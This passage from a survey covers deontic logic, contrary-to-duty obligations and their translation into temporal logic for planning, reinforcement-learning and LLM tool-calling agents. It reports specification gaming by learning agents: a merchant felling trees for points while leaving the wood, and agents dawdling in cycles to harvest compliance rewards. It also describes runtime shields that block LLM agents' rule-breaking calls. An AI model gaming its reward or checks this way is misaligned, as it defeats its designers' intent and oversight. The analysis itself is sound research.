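Deontic logicians meet the same difficulty when they try to remove Chisholm's contradiction by putting the whole conditional in his third sentence inside the operator, as O(¬h → ¬t). The formulas are then consistent, but O(¬h → ¬t) follows from Oh. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to a parallel inference about promises, because the duty to apologise for breaking a promise does not seem to follow from the duty to keep it.

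### The act and the offence

An engineer writing a secondary duty has to decide when it begins. In the usual form of a contrary-to-duty obligation, ¬p → Oq, the duty to do q begins whenever p doesn't happen, even if nobody was obliged to do p at the time. Governatori's compensatory obligations begin only when somebody violates a duty in force. So if somebody was authorised not to do p, only the first form imposes the duty to do q.

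In the Privacy Act, A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread and C for a court order. There are two candidates for the duty to destroy:

- The act starts the duty: G(A → FB).
- The offence starts the duty: G((A ∧ ¬C) → FB).

Suppose a court orders the company to collect a customer's records and preserve them as evidence. If the company obeys, A and C are true at t1 and B is never true. G(A → FB) is false on this run, so the company would break the rule by obeying the court. G((A ∧ ¬C) → FB) is true on the same run.

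For other rules, the act is the right condition. A rule that anybody who slaughters an animal must stun it first should apply to both licensed slaughterhouses and poachers. LTL can express either version once the engineer has chosen one, but she has to write out the normative condition as facts, as with the tram-lane rule.

Neufeld and colleagues define a secondary duty as one that applies when the primary duty applies and the agent does not fulfil it. If the primary duty is O(p|q), the secondary duty is O(r|s), where s is equivalent to q ∧ ¬p. This works only if q already contains the exceptions. If the ban on collecting is written as O(¬A|¬C), the duty to destroy correctly begins when A ∧ ¬C is true. If the drafter instead writes the ban without a condition and adds the court order as a separate permission, the duty begins whenever A is true, and the company again has to destroy evidence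 that the court order allowed it to collect.

### Full and weak compliance

Neufeld and colleagues extend Governatori's distinction between compliance and weak compliance to any set of norms:

- A run is fully compliant if it violates no obligation in the set.
- A run is weakly compliant if, for every obligation O(p|q) that it violates, the set contains a secondary duty O(r|s), with s equivalent to q ∧ ¬p, that it does not violate.

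A fully compliant run violates nothing, so it is also weakly compliant, although Alechina and colleagues reserved "weakly compliant" for runs with at least one breach. Both definitions apply to whole runs, so a run with 99 gentle killings and one cruel one violates the duty of gentleness and is not weakly compliant.

Suppose a code contains a primary duty O(p|q) and its secondary duty O(r|q ∧ ¬p), and no other obligation conflicts with them. An engineer who wants a single formula for the code has to choose between full and weak compliance. Neufeld and colleagues prove that either choice usually makes one of the duties redundant.

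The secondary duty does not change which runs fully comply with the code. A run that complies with the whole code still complies if we delete the secondary duty. Conversely, a run that complies with the remaining duties complies with the primary duty, so it has no state in which q is true and p is false. The secondary duty therefore never applies on this run, and the run cannot violate it. In LTL terms, G(q → p) entails G((q ∧ ¬p) → r).

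Under weak compliance, the primary duty is redundant if no other rule depends on its being in force and the secondary duty has no secondary duty of its own.

1. Suppose that a run is weakly compliant with the code without the primary duty. If the run also fulfils the primary duty, there is nothing more to show. If it violates the primary duty, the secondary duty applies at some point. The run cannot have violated the secondary duty, because the code contains no further duty that would make good that violation. So the run has kept the secondary duty, which is what weak compliance demands of a run that violates the primary one.
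2. Suppose that a run is weakly compliant with the whole code. Deleting the primary duty leaves fewer obligations to violate, and each remaining violation still has its secondary duty. The run is therefore weakly compliant with the smaller code.

The second direction assumes that the primary duty is not itself a reparation for another violation. This can fail when duties form a longer chain.

The condition about dependent rules excludes the Privacy Act, because section 3, on medical information, depends on the ban in section 1. If parliament deleted section 1, everybody would be permitted to collect personal information, in the sense that nobody would be forbidden to. Everybody would then be permitted to collect medical information too, and the company in Governatori's test case would have committed no offence.

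Chisholm's example meets the conditions if we treat it as a single situation and leave out time. The primary duty is h, and its secondary duty is ¬t when h is false. The duty to tell the neighbours when he goes has no secondary duty, so Jones must keep it to be weakly compliant. Deleting the primary duty leaves h → t and ¬h → ¬t, which together are equivalent to h ↔ t. Jones is therefore weakly compliant as long as he announces a visit exactly when he makes one, even if he never helps anybody.

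### Fines and murders

A formula can leave out the primary duty when the secondary duty fully makes up for the breach. If a library is content to have either the book on time or the money, G(late → F pay) is enough, where late means that the borrower has missed the due date. The Privacy Act formula that used the atomic fact "allowed" also left out the primary duty. It had a conjunct about destroying what the company had collected, but none against collecting personal information illegally.

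Even in these cases, the formula doesn't capture Governatori's view that a compensated breach is still less ideal than no breach. A company that collects illegally every day and destroys everything unread satisfies the formula, just as a company that never collects anything does. A court that only has to decide whether the company is liable can ignore this difference, but a regulator who wants fewer illegal collections cannot.

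Weak compliance gives an absurd result for murder. Applied to "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently", it reduces to G(k → g), which an assassin who always uses a painless poison satisfies. Neufeld and colleagues comment that the duty to kill gently should not be a licence to murder. Neufeld therefore distinguishes compensatory duties from "sub-ideal" ones. When the secondary duty is sub-ideal, the agent should violate the primary duty only if it has no choice, and keeping the secondary duty only means it has violated one obligation instead of two.

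Compensatory and sub-ideal duties have the same logical form. In the Privacy Act, the pair is O(¬A|¬C) and O(FB|A ∧ ¬C), and in the rules about killing it is O(¬k) and O(g|k). Governatori accepts that a duty may look like a compensatory obligation without compensating for anything in law. Software cannot determine from the formulas alone whether a secondary duty excuses the breach, so a person has to supply that information.

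Neufeld and colleagues' program for translating codes into LTL always uses full compliance. Given the two rules about killing, it would mark both {k} and {k, g} as bad, because killing is forbidden either way, and its formula would be equivalent to G¬k. They suggest deleting the primary duty from the code by hand when weak compliance is the right notion, but neither notion is right for murder.

### Three runs and two truth values

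Suppose three runs differ only at s1, where the agent kills nobody on the first, kills gently on the second, and kills cruelly on the third. The rules imply that the first run is best and the third is worst.

| Run | True at s1 | G¬k | G(k → g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no killing | neither k nor g | true | true |
| gentle killing | k and g | false | true |
| cruel killing | k only | false | false |

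G¬k is false of both the run with a gentle killing and the run with a cruel one, so it does not distinguish them. G(k → g) is true of the run with a gentle killing, but also of the run with no killing. Combining the two formulas does not help because G¬k entails G(k → g), which makes their conjunction equivalent to G¬k and their disjunction equivalent to G(k → g). Governatori's operator ⊗ does not help either, since ¬k ⊗ g is true of the runs with no killing and with a gentle killing, and false of the run with a cruel one. No formula can give all three runs different truth values, because there are only two.

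The engineer can solve the problem by keeping the formulas separate and ranking them, as the planner for automated driving ranks traffic rules. G¬k ranks above G(k → g), which is used only to compare runs that both satisfy or both violate G¬k. The run with no killing is then best because it alone satisfies G¬k, and the run with the gentle killing is better than the run with the cruel one because it satisfies G(k → g). In this example, counting the duties that each run violates gives the same order.

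Alechina and colleagues' three formulas for the Privacy Act sort runs into three groups but do not rank the groups. A reader can tell from the names that full compliance is better than weak compliance, but an agent with only the formulas could not. The rules about killing require an order over runs, but a single LTL formula can only divide runs into two groups. Neufeld notes that someone choosing among violating runs wants to know how much each violates the norms, and that LTL alone cannot express this.

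### A chain of three duties

Secondary duties can have secondary duties of their own. Suppose the code also requires anyone who kills cruelly to confess, at that moment or later. This duty adds a third formula and a fourth run to distinguish.

| Run | G¬k | G(k → g) | G((k ∧ ¬g) → F confess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no killing | true | true | true |
| gentle killing | false | true | true |
| cruel killing, with a confession | false | false | true |
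| cruel killing, no confession | false | false | false |

Each formula entails the one to its right, so a chain of n duties has n + 1 grades, from keeping every duty to breaking them all. A single formula can only split these grades into two groups, and the engineer has to choose where to split them.

Under weak compliance, that line falls between the gentle killing and the cruel ones. An agent that kills cruelly and confesses is not weakly compliant, because it has violated the ban on killing without keeping the duty attached to that ban, which is to kill gently. If we delete the ban, the same run becomes weakly compliant, because its only remaining violation is the lack of gentleness, which the confession repairs. Because deleting the primary duty can change the verdict in this way, Neufeld and colleagues require that the secondary duty has no secondary duty of its own.

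Deleting the duty of gentleness instead causes a different problem. It is the primary duty for the duty to confess, and the pair meets all the conditions that Neufeld and colleagues state, so their result implies that the duty of gentleness is redundant under weak compliance. But the run with the gentle killing is weakly compliant only if the code includes that duty, because gentleness makes good the breach of the ban. The duty to confess cannot do so, since it applies only to cruel killings. The result needs one more condition, that the deleted duty is not itself the secondary duty of another rule.

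### Planning with ranked formulas

Robot-planning researchers have developed languages for ranking temporal formulas. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, add a connective called ordered disjunction to LTLf. We can write it as φ ≫ ψ, meaning "φ if possible, and otherwise at least ψ". When n LTLf formulas are joined in this way, a run's dissatisfaction score is i/(n + 1), where i is the position of the first formula it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none.

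For G¬k ≫ G(k → g), the run with no killing scores 1/3, the gentle killing 2/3 and the cruel killing 1. Adding the duty to confess at the end of the list gives the four runs in the last table the scores 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The engineer has to put the primary duty first, because with G(k → g) ≫ G¬k, the run with no killing and the gentle killing both satisfy the first formula and score 1/3.

Li and colleagues also define a "prioritised conjunction" for combining preferences of unequal importance. It doesn't suit a primary and a secondary duty, because a run must satisfy each part to some degree or it gets the worst score. Applied to G¬k and G(k → g), it works like an ordinary "and", so the gentle and cruel killings both score 1.

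Their planner translates the ranked formula into a weighted automaton and computes a policy with the lowest expected score. They tested it on a simulated robot on a 64-cell grid, which sometimes slips into the wrong cell and gets stuck if it enters a hole. Its ranked task was to reach region b, or failing that, region a or c. From most starting cells, the resulting policy was more likely to reach b than a policy for the unranked task "reach a, b or c", which was more likely to reach a or c.

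Li and colleagues' scores put all runs in a single order, but a legal code may not settle, for example, whether trespass is worse than a late delivery. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2022) does not assume that every two outcomes are comparable, so an engineer can leave such pairs unranked.

Scores also settle comparisons that the two rules about killing leave open. A policy that certainly leads to a gentle killing has an expected score of 2/3. A policy with an even chance of no killing and of a cruel killing has the same expected score, (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3, so the planner is indifferent between them. This tie comes from the even spacing of the scores. The scores don't reflect how often the agent kills. A run with a hundred gentle killings scores 2/3, while a run with a single cruel killing scores 1/3.

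## What does a logic with an explicit "ought" add, and at what cost?

A planner can rank formulas, but somebody first has to work out from the legal text which formulas to write. Defeasible deontic logic takes over part of that work. Its user writes down rules, exceptions and priorities much as they stand in the text, and a theorem prover derives which obligations are in force. Part of the town's traffic code might look like this:

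| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Robots must stay off the crossing when the light is red. | red ⇒ O(¬crossing) |
| A robot may cross when an officer waves it on. | wave ⇒ P(crossing) |
| The wave does not count while a pedestrian is on the crossing. | red, pedestrian ⇒ O(¬crossing), ranked above the officer's rule |
| A race marshal's flag counts as an officer's wave. | flag → wave |

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule, which can have exceptions, and the single arrow a strict rule, which cannot. The last rule is a counts-as rule: it defines a legal term and imposes no duty. Leaving strict rules aside, an obligation O(p) follows if

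- some rule for O(p) applies, meaning that all its conditions are true; and
- for every applicable rule against p, some applicable rule for O(p) outranks it.

At a red light with nobody around, no other rule opposes the red-light rule, so the robot must stay off the crossing. If an officer waves the robot through, the officer's rule also applies and no applicable rule outranks it, so the obligation to stay off no longer follows. If a pedestrian then steps onto the crossing, the pedestrian rule outranks the officer's rule and the obligation returns.

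Rankings also settle conflicts between duties. Suppose the town adds the rule siren ⇒ O(crossing), which requires a robot with an ambulance behind it to clear the lane. At a red light, this rule and the red-light rule cancel each other, like the two park rules, unless the town ranks one higher.

### Is this permitted now?

Suppose the robot is waiting at a red light and an officer waves. To find out whether the robot may cross, the prover tries to derive O(¬crossing) and fails, so crossing is permitted. The failed derivation also shows that the officer's rule blocked the obligation, which makes this a strong permission. At a green light no rule applies, so the permission is weak.

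The compiled formula G((red ∧ ¬wave) → ¬crossing) is not enough to answer the question in general. If the robot crossed illegally this morning, the formula is false of the run whatever the robot does now. An engineer can drop the G and test only the present state, with crossing added. But a formula for a whole code also covers other rules, and if the parcel box is unlocked in breach of one of them, the state fails the test whether or not the robot crosses. Keeping one formula per rule solves that problem, but the formulas still do not distinguish what the officer has permitted from what the code does not mention.

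Rules can also have obligations among their conditions, which LTL has no symbol for. With the letters used earlier, the Privacy Act becomes four rules:

- ⇒ O(¬A)
- C ⇒ P(A)
- O(¬A) ⇒ O(¬D)
- O(¬A), A ⇒ O(B)

In Governatori's test case there is no court order, so O(¬A) follows. O(¬D) then follows, which makes the medical collection a breach, and because A has happened, the company owes B. With a court order, none of these obligations follows. These results match the lawyers' verdict, and nobody had to work out beforehand that a court order matters for medical information. If parliament adds an exception for consent, the drafter adds consent ⇒ P(A) and leaves the other rules unchanged. People must still read the Act correctly to write the four rules, but they no longer have to combine them.

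### From rules to a formula

The program with which Neufeld and colleagues compile such rules into LTL marks a set of atomic facts as bad if the prover can derive an obligation to do p from it but cannot derive p. Take the facts red, crossing and wave, with the first two rules of the traffic code:

| Facts true | Is O(¬crossing) derivable? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | fine |
| red | yes, and the robot is off the crossing | fine |
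| crossing | no | fine |
| wave | no | fine |
| red, crossing | yes, and the robot is on the crossing | bad |
| red, wave | no, the officer's rule blocks it | fine |
| crossing, wave | no | fine |
| red, crossing, wave | no, the officer's rule blocks it | fine |

The prover must be given the absent facts as well as the present ones. Otherwise, when only red is true, it could not prove ¬crossing and would treat waiting at a red light as a breach. The program then uses G to forbid the single bad set of facts.

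Neufeld and colleagues state that the formula is true of exactly the runs that break no rule, provided that the rules mention only atomic facts or concepts that counts-as rules define from them. Their proof is sound in one direction. If a run breaks a rule at some state, the facts at that state form a bad set and the formula is false.

In the other direction, they argue that if the formula is false, the facts at some state must form a bad set. This does not follow for the printed formula, because it omits the absent facts, as with the officer's wave, and so forbids some lawful states. The same problem affects duties without exceptions. If the robot must keep its box locked whenever it has a parcel on board, then {parcel} is bad and {parcel, locked} is fine, but the printed conjunct is G¬parcel, which forbids the robot from ever carrying a parcel. The printed formula therefore accepts only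 lawful runs but may reject many of them. Adding the absent facts, as in G¬(red ∧ crossing ∧ ¬wave), makes both directions hold.

The guarantee covers only standing duties, because the program checks one state at a time. Given parcel ⇒ O(door) as the rule that a parcel must eventually arrive, the program would mark the robot as in breach before it left the depot.

A single call to the prover takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, so most of the computing time comes from the number of calls, which grows exponentially with the number of state labels. The small computer game on which Neufeld and colleagues tried the method has 29 labels, which gives about 537 million possible sets of labels, though a program can skip labels that no rule mentions. All the calls happen before training, so the trained agent never consults a prover, but changing the rules usually means retraining it.

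### Norms about actions

Many norms concern actions, but the labels of an MDP describe only states. Neufeld and colleagues give two examples of the resulting errors. If a driver must stop at a red light, the program marks every state with a red light as bad, because no label records stopping. If a driver is forbidden to drink, the program marks no state as bad, although drinking in any of them would be an offence.

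The remedy is to describe an action by the facts that hold before and after it. The program adds each possible action to each set of facts and calls the prover again. If the action fulfils the duties that made a set bad, the program no longer counts that set as bad and requires the corresponding change of facts at the next step. If the action causes a breach in an otherwise harmless set, the program forbids the corresponding change.

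Neufeld and colleagues do not claim the same guarantee here, because different actions can change the facts in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot may not hand its parcel to a passer-by. The formula forbids the change from "parcel on board" to "no parcel on board", so the robot also violates it when a thief grabs the parcel. Another problem arises when several actions could fulfil a duty. As printed, the algorithm requires the first suitable action it tests, so the formula can forbid the others. For example, the robot may have to stop even if turning back would also count as giving way.

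### Obligations and time in one language

Dinesh and colleagues' extension of LTL keeps permissions and references between statements in the language and resolves them while checking a run. An engineer labels each statement as an obligation or a permission, and the conditions of one statement can refer to what follows from another. The blood-bank rule becomes "if x is a donation, and statement 2 does not allow x to go untested, then the bank must test x".

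As the software reads the run, it attaches a statement's conclusion to every state where the statement's conditions hold, whether or not anyone acts on it. In one example, a blood bank takes two donations, one of source plasma and one that needs a test. If the bank never tests the second, the software raises an alarm but keeps its note that a test is due. A rule that depends on the duty to test therefore still works after the breach.

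This logic has strong permissions, in the form of exceptions, and obligations that persist after they are violated. It could also express a reparation, such as "if statement 1 requires a test and nobody ever does one, the bank must discard the donation". But a run conforms only if it breaks no obligation, so discarding the donation would not make a run without the required test conform. The language also cannot directly express rules that require somebody to permit something.

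Checking is slow in the worst case, because each reference requires the software to decide whether one LTL formula entails another. This problem is coNP-complete with only "always" and PSPACE-complete with "until". No known method solves either kind quickly in every case. The number of notes also grows with the number of donations. In the regulations that Dinesh and colleagues studied, however, one note was always enough to resolve a reference, so before checking they could replace each reference with the conditions of the statement it points to. For the testing rule, this produces the formula an engineer would have written by hand. Their prototype did this for twelve sentences in 26 seconds. It then checked synthetic records of 100 donations in 12 seconds and of 10,000 in about 17 minutes.

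A different approach represents norms by transitions instead of formulas. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) models a normative system as a set of forbidden transitions in a branching-time model, where each transition belongs to the agent that causes it. To see what happens if only some agents comply, they delete those agents' forbidden transitions and check whether the designer's goal holds in the remaining model.

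Suppose four agents share one printer, two scanners and three computers, and a norm requires any agent that holds everything it needs to give it all back. The goal is that every agent gets what it needs again and again. Two of the agents need the printer, and both must comply because either could otherwise keep it forever. At least one of the other two must also comply, or they could keep both scanners.

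In the logic of Ågotnes and colleagues, a permission is only the absence of a prohibition. Violations cause no contradiction, because the model keeps the forbidden transitions of agents who do not comply. Ågotnes and colleagues deliberately leave out sanctions, so there is no reparation. Checking whether a goal holds when one given group complies takes polynomial time. Checking whether it holds whenever that group complies, whoever else does, is co-NP-complete, because the number of possible groups doubles with each agent. This second check also takes polynomial time if the goal is about all runs, since further compliance only removes runs. A goal that requires some run to exist can fail when more agents comply.

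Mellema and Dignum (2022) deal with reparation directly in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, written for people who build simulations of societies in which agents must react to one another's offences. Like Anderson, they define duties in terms of violations, but each violation is indexed by a norm, an agent and a time, as in "agent a violated norm i at time t by bringing about φ". A hundred entries into danger can therefore count as a hundred violations. Separate operators express that somebody has repaired a violation or been punished for it. Once a violation has occurred, the statement that it occurred stays true for ever, even after a repair.

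In their example, people may not drop litter in a plaza. A breach activates another norm, which obliges the offender to pick up the litter before leaving and imposes a fine for failing to do so. A further norm obliges bystanders to call the offender out.

The framework handles violation and reparation much better than permission. Mellema and Dignum define operators for obligation and prohibition, but none for strong permission. Their definitions also have odd consequences. Somebody who throws a can commits one violation by throwing it and another by littering, and a tenant who still owes May's rent has no obligation yet to pay June's. They leave open whether any program can decide every question in the full logic, so it is unknown how much computation checking would take.

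### Asking the prover at every step

The normative supervisor keeps the rules outside the agent and consults them while the agent acts. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni built it together with Governatori. In each state, it works as follows:

1. The supervisor turns the labels of the state into facts and adds them to the rules.
2. The prover derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
3. If one action is obligatory, the supervisor offers the agent only that action. Otherwise it withholds the forbidden ones.
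4. If no action is left, the supervisor counts the applicable rules that each action conflicts with, and offers the actions with the fewest.

The agent then takes the remaining action it expects to bring the most reward. Suppose the light turns red while the robot is on the crossing, and the code has the contrary-to-duty rule "red, crossing ⇒ O(advance)". The supervisor then allows only advancing. G(red → ¬crossing) is already false by then, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one action to another. The count in step 4 is a cruder guide because it gives a rule about chimes the same weight as a rule about red lights.

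Every step needs a call to the prover. Each call takes little compute, but an agent may take millions of steps. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor also prevents the agent from planning ahead. Suppose the quickest route to a customer leads down a one-way street to a yard that robots are forbidden to enter. Driving into the street breaks no rule, so the supervisor allows it. At the yard, entering and turning back both break a rule. An agent that had learned from a compiled formula could have avoided the street.

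### Behaving, explaining, revising

For a fixed code of standing duties, the corrected formula and the rules agree on which runs are lawful. As long as a lawful action is available, an agent can do the right thing without representing "ought". The rules change its behaviour mainly after a breach or when every action is a breach, because they still distinguish between the options in those cases.

The difference is greater for people who have to explain the robot's behaviour or change its code. If the robot stops although an officer is waving it on, an engineer with the rules can see that the pedestrian rule applied and outranked the officer's, whereas with the formula she can see only that crossing would have produced a forbidden set of facts. The supervisor can also record the facts, the rules and the actions available to the agent for each violation.

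Explicit obligations also make it possible to judge the rules themselves. In *Governing Governance*, a doctoral thesis on laws that constrain other laws, King (2016) considers a rule against obliging anybody to store a user's communications data without consent. He argues that such rules are simpler to state when the logic represents obligations explicitly. The European Court of Justice judged a rule in this way when it found that the EU's Data Retention Directive, which required the storage of such data, violated the EU's human rights charter. The directive breached the charter by imposing the obligation, so the breach would remain even if every telephone company ignored the directive and stored nothing, and no formula about the companies' runs could express it.

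King also describes a program that repairs rule sets that break higher rules. It searches for the smallest additions, deletions and modifications of counts-as rules that restore compliance, and keeps the result as close as possible to what the drafters intended. The program needs the rules themselves as input, because it could work out from a compiled formula which runs to accept or reject, but not which clause to amend.

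## What does a learning agent do with a norm written as a single formula?

An agent that learns from rewards has difficulty with any temporal formula, because its reward depends only on the present state and action, while the truth of the formula depends on the whole run. When a robot reaches the customer's door, for example, the present state does not show whether it crossed at red on the way. Engineers therefore translate the formula into an automaton, as the monitors for business processes do, and use the automaton's state as a memory of the run. Neufeld and colleagues describe the usual procedure.

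The automaton for G(red → ¬crossing) needs only two states, "clean" and "broken". It starts in "clean", moves to "broken" as soon as it reads a set of facts with both red and crossing, and never returns. The engineer pairs every state of the environment with every state of the automaton, which gives an MDP called the product. If the environment has 1,000 states, the product has 2,000, and a robot at the door is in a different state depending on whether it has already broken the rule. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest probability of reaching a part of the product where the automaton accepts forever. For the traffic rule, this is the probability of never crossing on red.

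Suppose the light has been green for a while. If the robot sets off now, there is a 10% chance that the light turns red before the robot reaches the other side, but there is no such risk if it waits for the next green. Setting off scores 0.9 and waiting scores 1, so the robot waits.

A shield instead uses the same formula to block risky actions. The engineer builds a simplified model of the environment, including other road users who may get in the way, and computes the probability that each action leads to a violation. The shield can then offer the agent only the safe actions, or let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice. With a 5% limit on the probability of violation, the shield prevents the robot from setting off late in the green phase and otherwise leaves it to pursue its ordinary reward.

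Engineers developed LTL-based learning methods for safety constraints. Neufeld, in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), found only one that explicitly addressed norms, and it handled only direct conflicts between duties with fixed weights.

### When every policy scores zero

Suppose the light turns red while the robot is halfway across. The automaton moves to "broken", and from then on the probability of satisfying the formula is zero. Driving on, stopping in the middle of the road and crossing at red again tomorrow all score zero. Every policy is then optimal, so the formula stops guiding the robot just when people most want it to behave well.

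What the robot does next depends on the rest of the design. If it breaks ties between policies by its ordinary reward, and that reward is for fast deliveries, it has no reason to stop at later red lights. A shield has a similar problem, because every action now leads to a violation with probability 1. A shield with a fixed limit on that probability blocks every action, and one that blocks only actions much riskier than the safest blocks none.

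The problem is worse when a single formula covers a whole code of norms. If the robot leaves its parcel box unlocked in the morning, the formula gives it no reason to respect the traffic rules for the rest of the day.

An unavoidable future breach creates the same tie as a past one. Repeated small risks can make such a breach certain. Suppose each crossing has an independent one-in-1,000 chance that the light fails and turns red too early. The probability of a clean record is about 37% after 1,000 crossings and less than 0.01% after 10,000. On an infinite run with endless deliveries, it is zero for careful and reckless robots alike. Only a robot that eventually stops crossing for good has a probability above zero, so maximising the probability leads the robot to retire to the depot. On a finite run, the careful robot does better than the reckless one, with about a 90% probability of a clean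 record over 100 crossings.

### The merchant and the bandits

Neufeld and colleagues tested compiled formulas in a small computer game. A merchant crosses a forest divided into cells, fells trees or breaks rocks, picks up the wood or ore, and sells it at a market on the far side. It earns points for gathering and for delivering. Bandits attack it in two dangerous areas, where it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in the version they tested. The merchant may not step straight back into the cell it has just left. Without norms, the highest-scoring route goes through the dangerous areas, and the merchant fights the bandits to get through.

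The environmental norms require the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, which the norms forbid, but the merchant may pick up wood if it has none yet. The program represents "picking up wood" as a change from "there is wood here" to "the merchant has collected something here". The resulting formula forbids this change when the merchant already has wood. The best route that satisfies the formula matches the route the merchant took under the normative supervisor, which consults a theorem prover at every step. On this route, the merchant still fells trees for the points and leaves the wood on the ground.

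Neufeld and colleagues then closed this loophole by counting felling as deforestation too, and added that whoever may pick up wood may also fell a tree. The second permission depends on the first, as in section 3 of the Privacy Act. The compiled formula handled this correctly, and the best route that satisfies the formula again matches the supervisor's, with one tree felled and collected.

The extended formula can forbid too much, however, because it describes "felling a tree" as a change from "there is a tree here" to "there is wood here". Neufeld and colleagues point out that if a cell next to a tree already had wood lying in it, a merchant with wood on board would be forbidden to walk from the tree to the wood, since walking there changes the labels in the same way as felling. Picking up wood does not have this problem, because no other action makes "collected" true. The problem comes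 from the list of atomic facts, not from LTL. If the engineer adds the agent's actions to the list, G((tree ∧ wood on board) → ¬fell) forbids felling a tree with wood on board and nothing else.

These norms also could not reveal the flaw that made the printed translation forbid crossing when an officer waves someone across. That flaw matters when an additional fact makes a forbidden act lawful. Here the additional fact, wood on board, makes a lawful act forbidden, so the translation can omit absent facts without error.

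The pacifist norms contain a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if it is in one, it must negotiate, which means handing over its goods. On this map it cannot reach the market without passing through one dangerous area, but it can avoid the other by taking a less profitable route. The merchant is meant to enter the unavoidable area, hand over its goods there and go round the other.

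The formula for full compliance is equivalent to G¬danger. It keeps the merchant at home, because leaving home leads to a point where every onward route passes through a dangerous area. Neufeld and colleagues get the formula for weak compliance by deleting the ban on dangerous areas. This formula requires only that the merchant hand over its goods whenever it is in a dangerous area, and the best route under it goes through both dangerous areas. The table shows the truth value of each formula on four possible routes.

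| Route | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| stay at home | true | true |
| enter only the unavoidable area and hand over the goods | false | true |
| enter both areas and hand over the goods in each | false | true |
| enter both areas and fight | false | false |

Both formulas give the intended route, in the second row, the same values as the route in the third. The choice therefore depends on the ordinary reward, and the route through both areas passes more resources. As a side effect, the weak formula as printed requires the merchant to have something to hand over, so a merchant that enters a dangerous area empty-handed violates it.

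Under the supervisor, the merchant did take the intended route. When only moves into danger remained, the supervisor offered the least bad ones, and once there was a choice, it withheld the move into the other area. But this result depended on the supervisor's inability to plan ahead, since leaving home breaks no norm. A supervisor that could plan ahead would have had to decide whether trading at the market is worth one breach, and the pacifist norms do not settle that. If the norm were a ban on killing, most people would want the merchant to stay at home.

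The evidence is thin. Neufeld and colleagues tested two small sets of norms on one map of a game. The game is deterministic, so a route satisfies a formula with probability 0 or 1, and the tests cannot show how an agent would weigh small risks of a breach. The researchers also did not train an agent with the formulas, because the shielding software they wanted to use was still under development. Instead, they picked the best routes by hand from those that satisfy each formula and compared them with the behaviour of an agent running under the supervisor. This comparison shows which routes the formulas allow, but not whether an agent would learn them.

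### Paying the agent to comply

An engineer can also turn a formula into a reward, as a technique called the restraining bolt does with LTLf formulas. At every step, the agent receives a fixed reward r if its run so far satisfies the formula. Neufeld and colleagues found in 2024 that this works badly for conditional norms. A run on which the condition has never been true satisfies the formula at every step, so the agent collects the reward before the norm has required anything of it. In their experiments, agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

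Their worked example uses a small map with a dangerous area, a rock and a tree. The merchant gets 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it delivers, and the formula G(tree → ¬extract) forbids it to fell the tree. As is usual in reinforcement learning, later points count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point received after n steps is worth 0.9ⁿ points now. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies for a merchant that starts in the dangerous area:

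| Policy | Points from the game | Rewards for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| spare the tree and deliver the ore | 75.37 | 6.513r |
| fell the tree and deliver both | 143.04 | 5.857r |
| stay and fail to escape 15 times, with a penalty of 50 at the end | −10.29 | 7.941r |

By felling the tree, the merchant gains 50 points at step 4 and 100 more at the market at step 10, but loses one reward of r at step 4. To deter the felling, r must be greater than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, which is 103.14. But staying in the dangerous area brings five more rewards than delivering the ore, and is the better policy unless r is less than 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. Neufeld and colleagues add that a different discount factor might help, but engineers may already have tuned it for the agent's main task.

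The figure of 103.14 holds only if a merchant who fells the tree loses a single reward. But G(tree → ¬extract) remains false after a breach, so unless somebody resets the automaton, the merchant loses the rewards for steps 4 to 9. The lower limit then drops to 22.01, and a reward of 40 makes lawful delivery the best of the three policies. But a shorter delay brings the problem back. If the merchant tries to escape once, fails, and then fights and delivers the ore, everything happens one step later. The merchant loses a tenth of 75.37 points but gains one more reward at step 10, worth 0.349r. If a failed attempt has no other penalty, the delay is worthwhile once r exceeds 21.62. Since r must exceed 22.01 to stop the merchant felling the tree, there is still no suitable reward.

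The merchant dawdles because the engineer rewards compliance at every step, so a longer journey earns more. Changing the logic would not fix this. In a deontic logic, too, a merchant that never goes near the tree has not broken the ban on felling it. If the engineer instead gives a single reward r at the end of the journey, and only if the merchant has complied, any r above about 194 deters the felling, and a delay only postpones the reward.

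But once a merchant has felled one tree, it has lost the single reward for compliance, so felling a second brings no further loss. This part of the fault does come from the logic, because a violated formula cannot become true again. Neufeld and colleagues responded by penalizing the agent for violations instead of rewarding it for compliance.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Since late 2025, several research groups have applied temporal rules to agents built on large language models. These agents carry out tasks by calling tools, such as one that looks up a booking and one that cancels it, and a run is the sequence of calls. The rules come from company policies, such as "check that no flight has been flown before cancelling a reservation". Software outside the model checks each proposed call against the rules, much like a shield, and engineers do not usually train the model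 on them.

These systems treat a breach mainly as something to prevent. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), software checks whether adding the proposed call to the run would break a rule. If it would, the software makes the model generate another call, and after too many failures it records an error message for the model's next attempt. On simulated customer-service tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of rule-abiding behaviour from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed while following the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%.

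Blocking a call does not show the agent what to do instead. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) observed agents that repeated blocked calls and never finished their tasks. Their system translates a company manual into LTL over finite runs and turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. Each position in the game records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. The system tells the agent which calls are unsafe and which make progress on an open duty, and it does not let the agent finish while a duty is open. This guidance ends at a breach, because a call that breaks a rule leads to a position with no compliant continuation, like the "broken" state of the traffic automaton.

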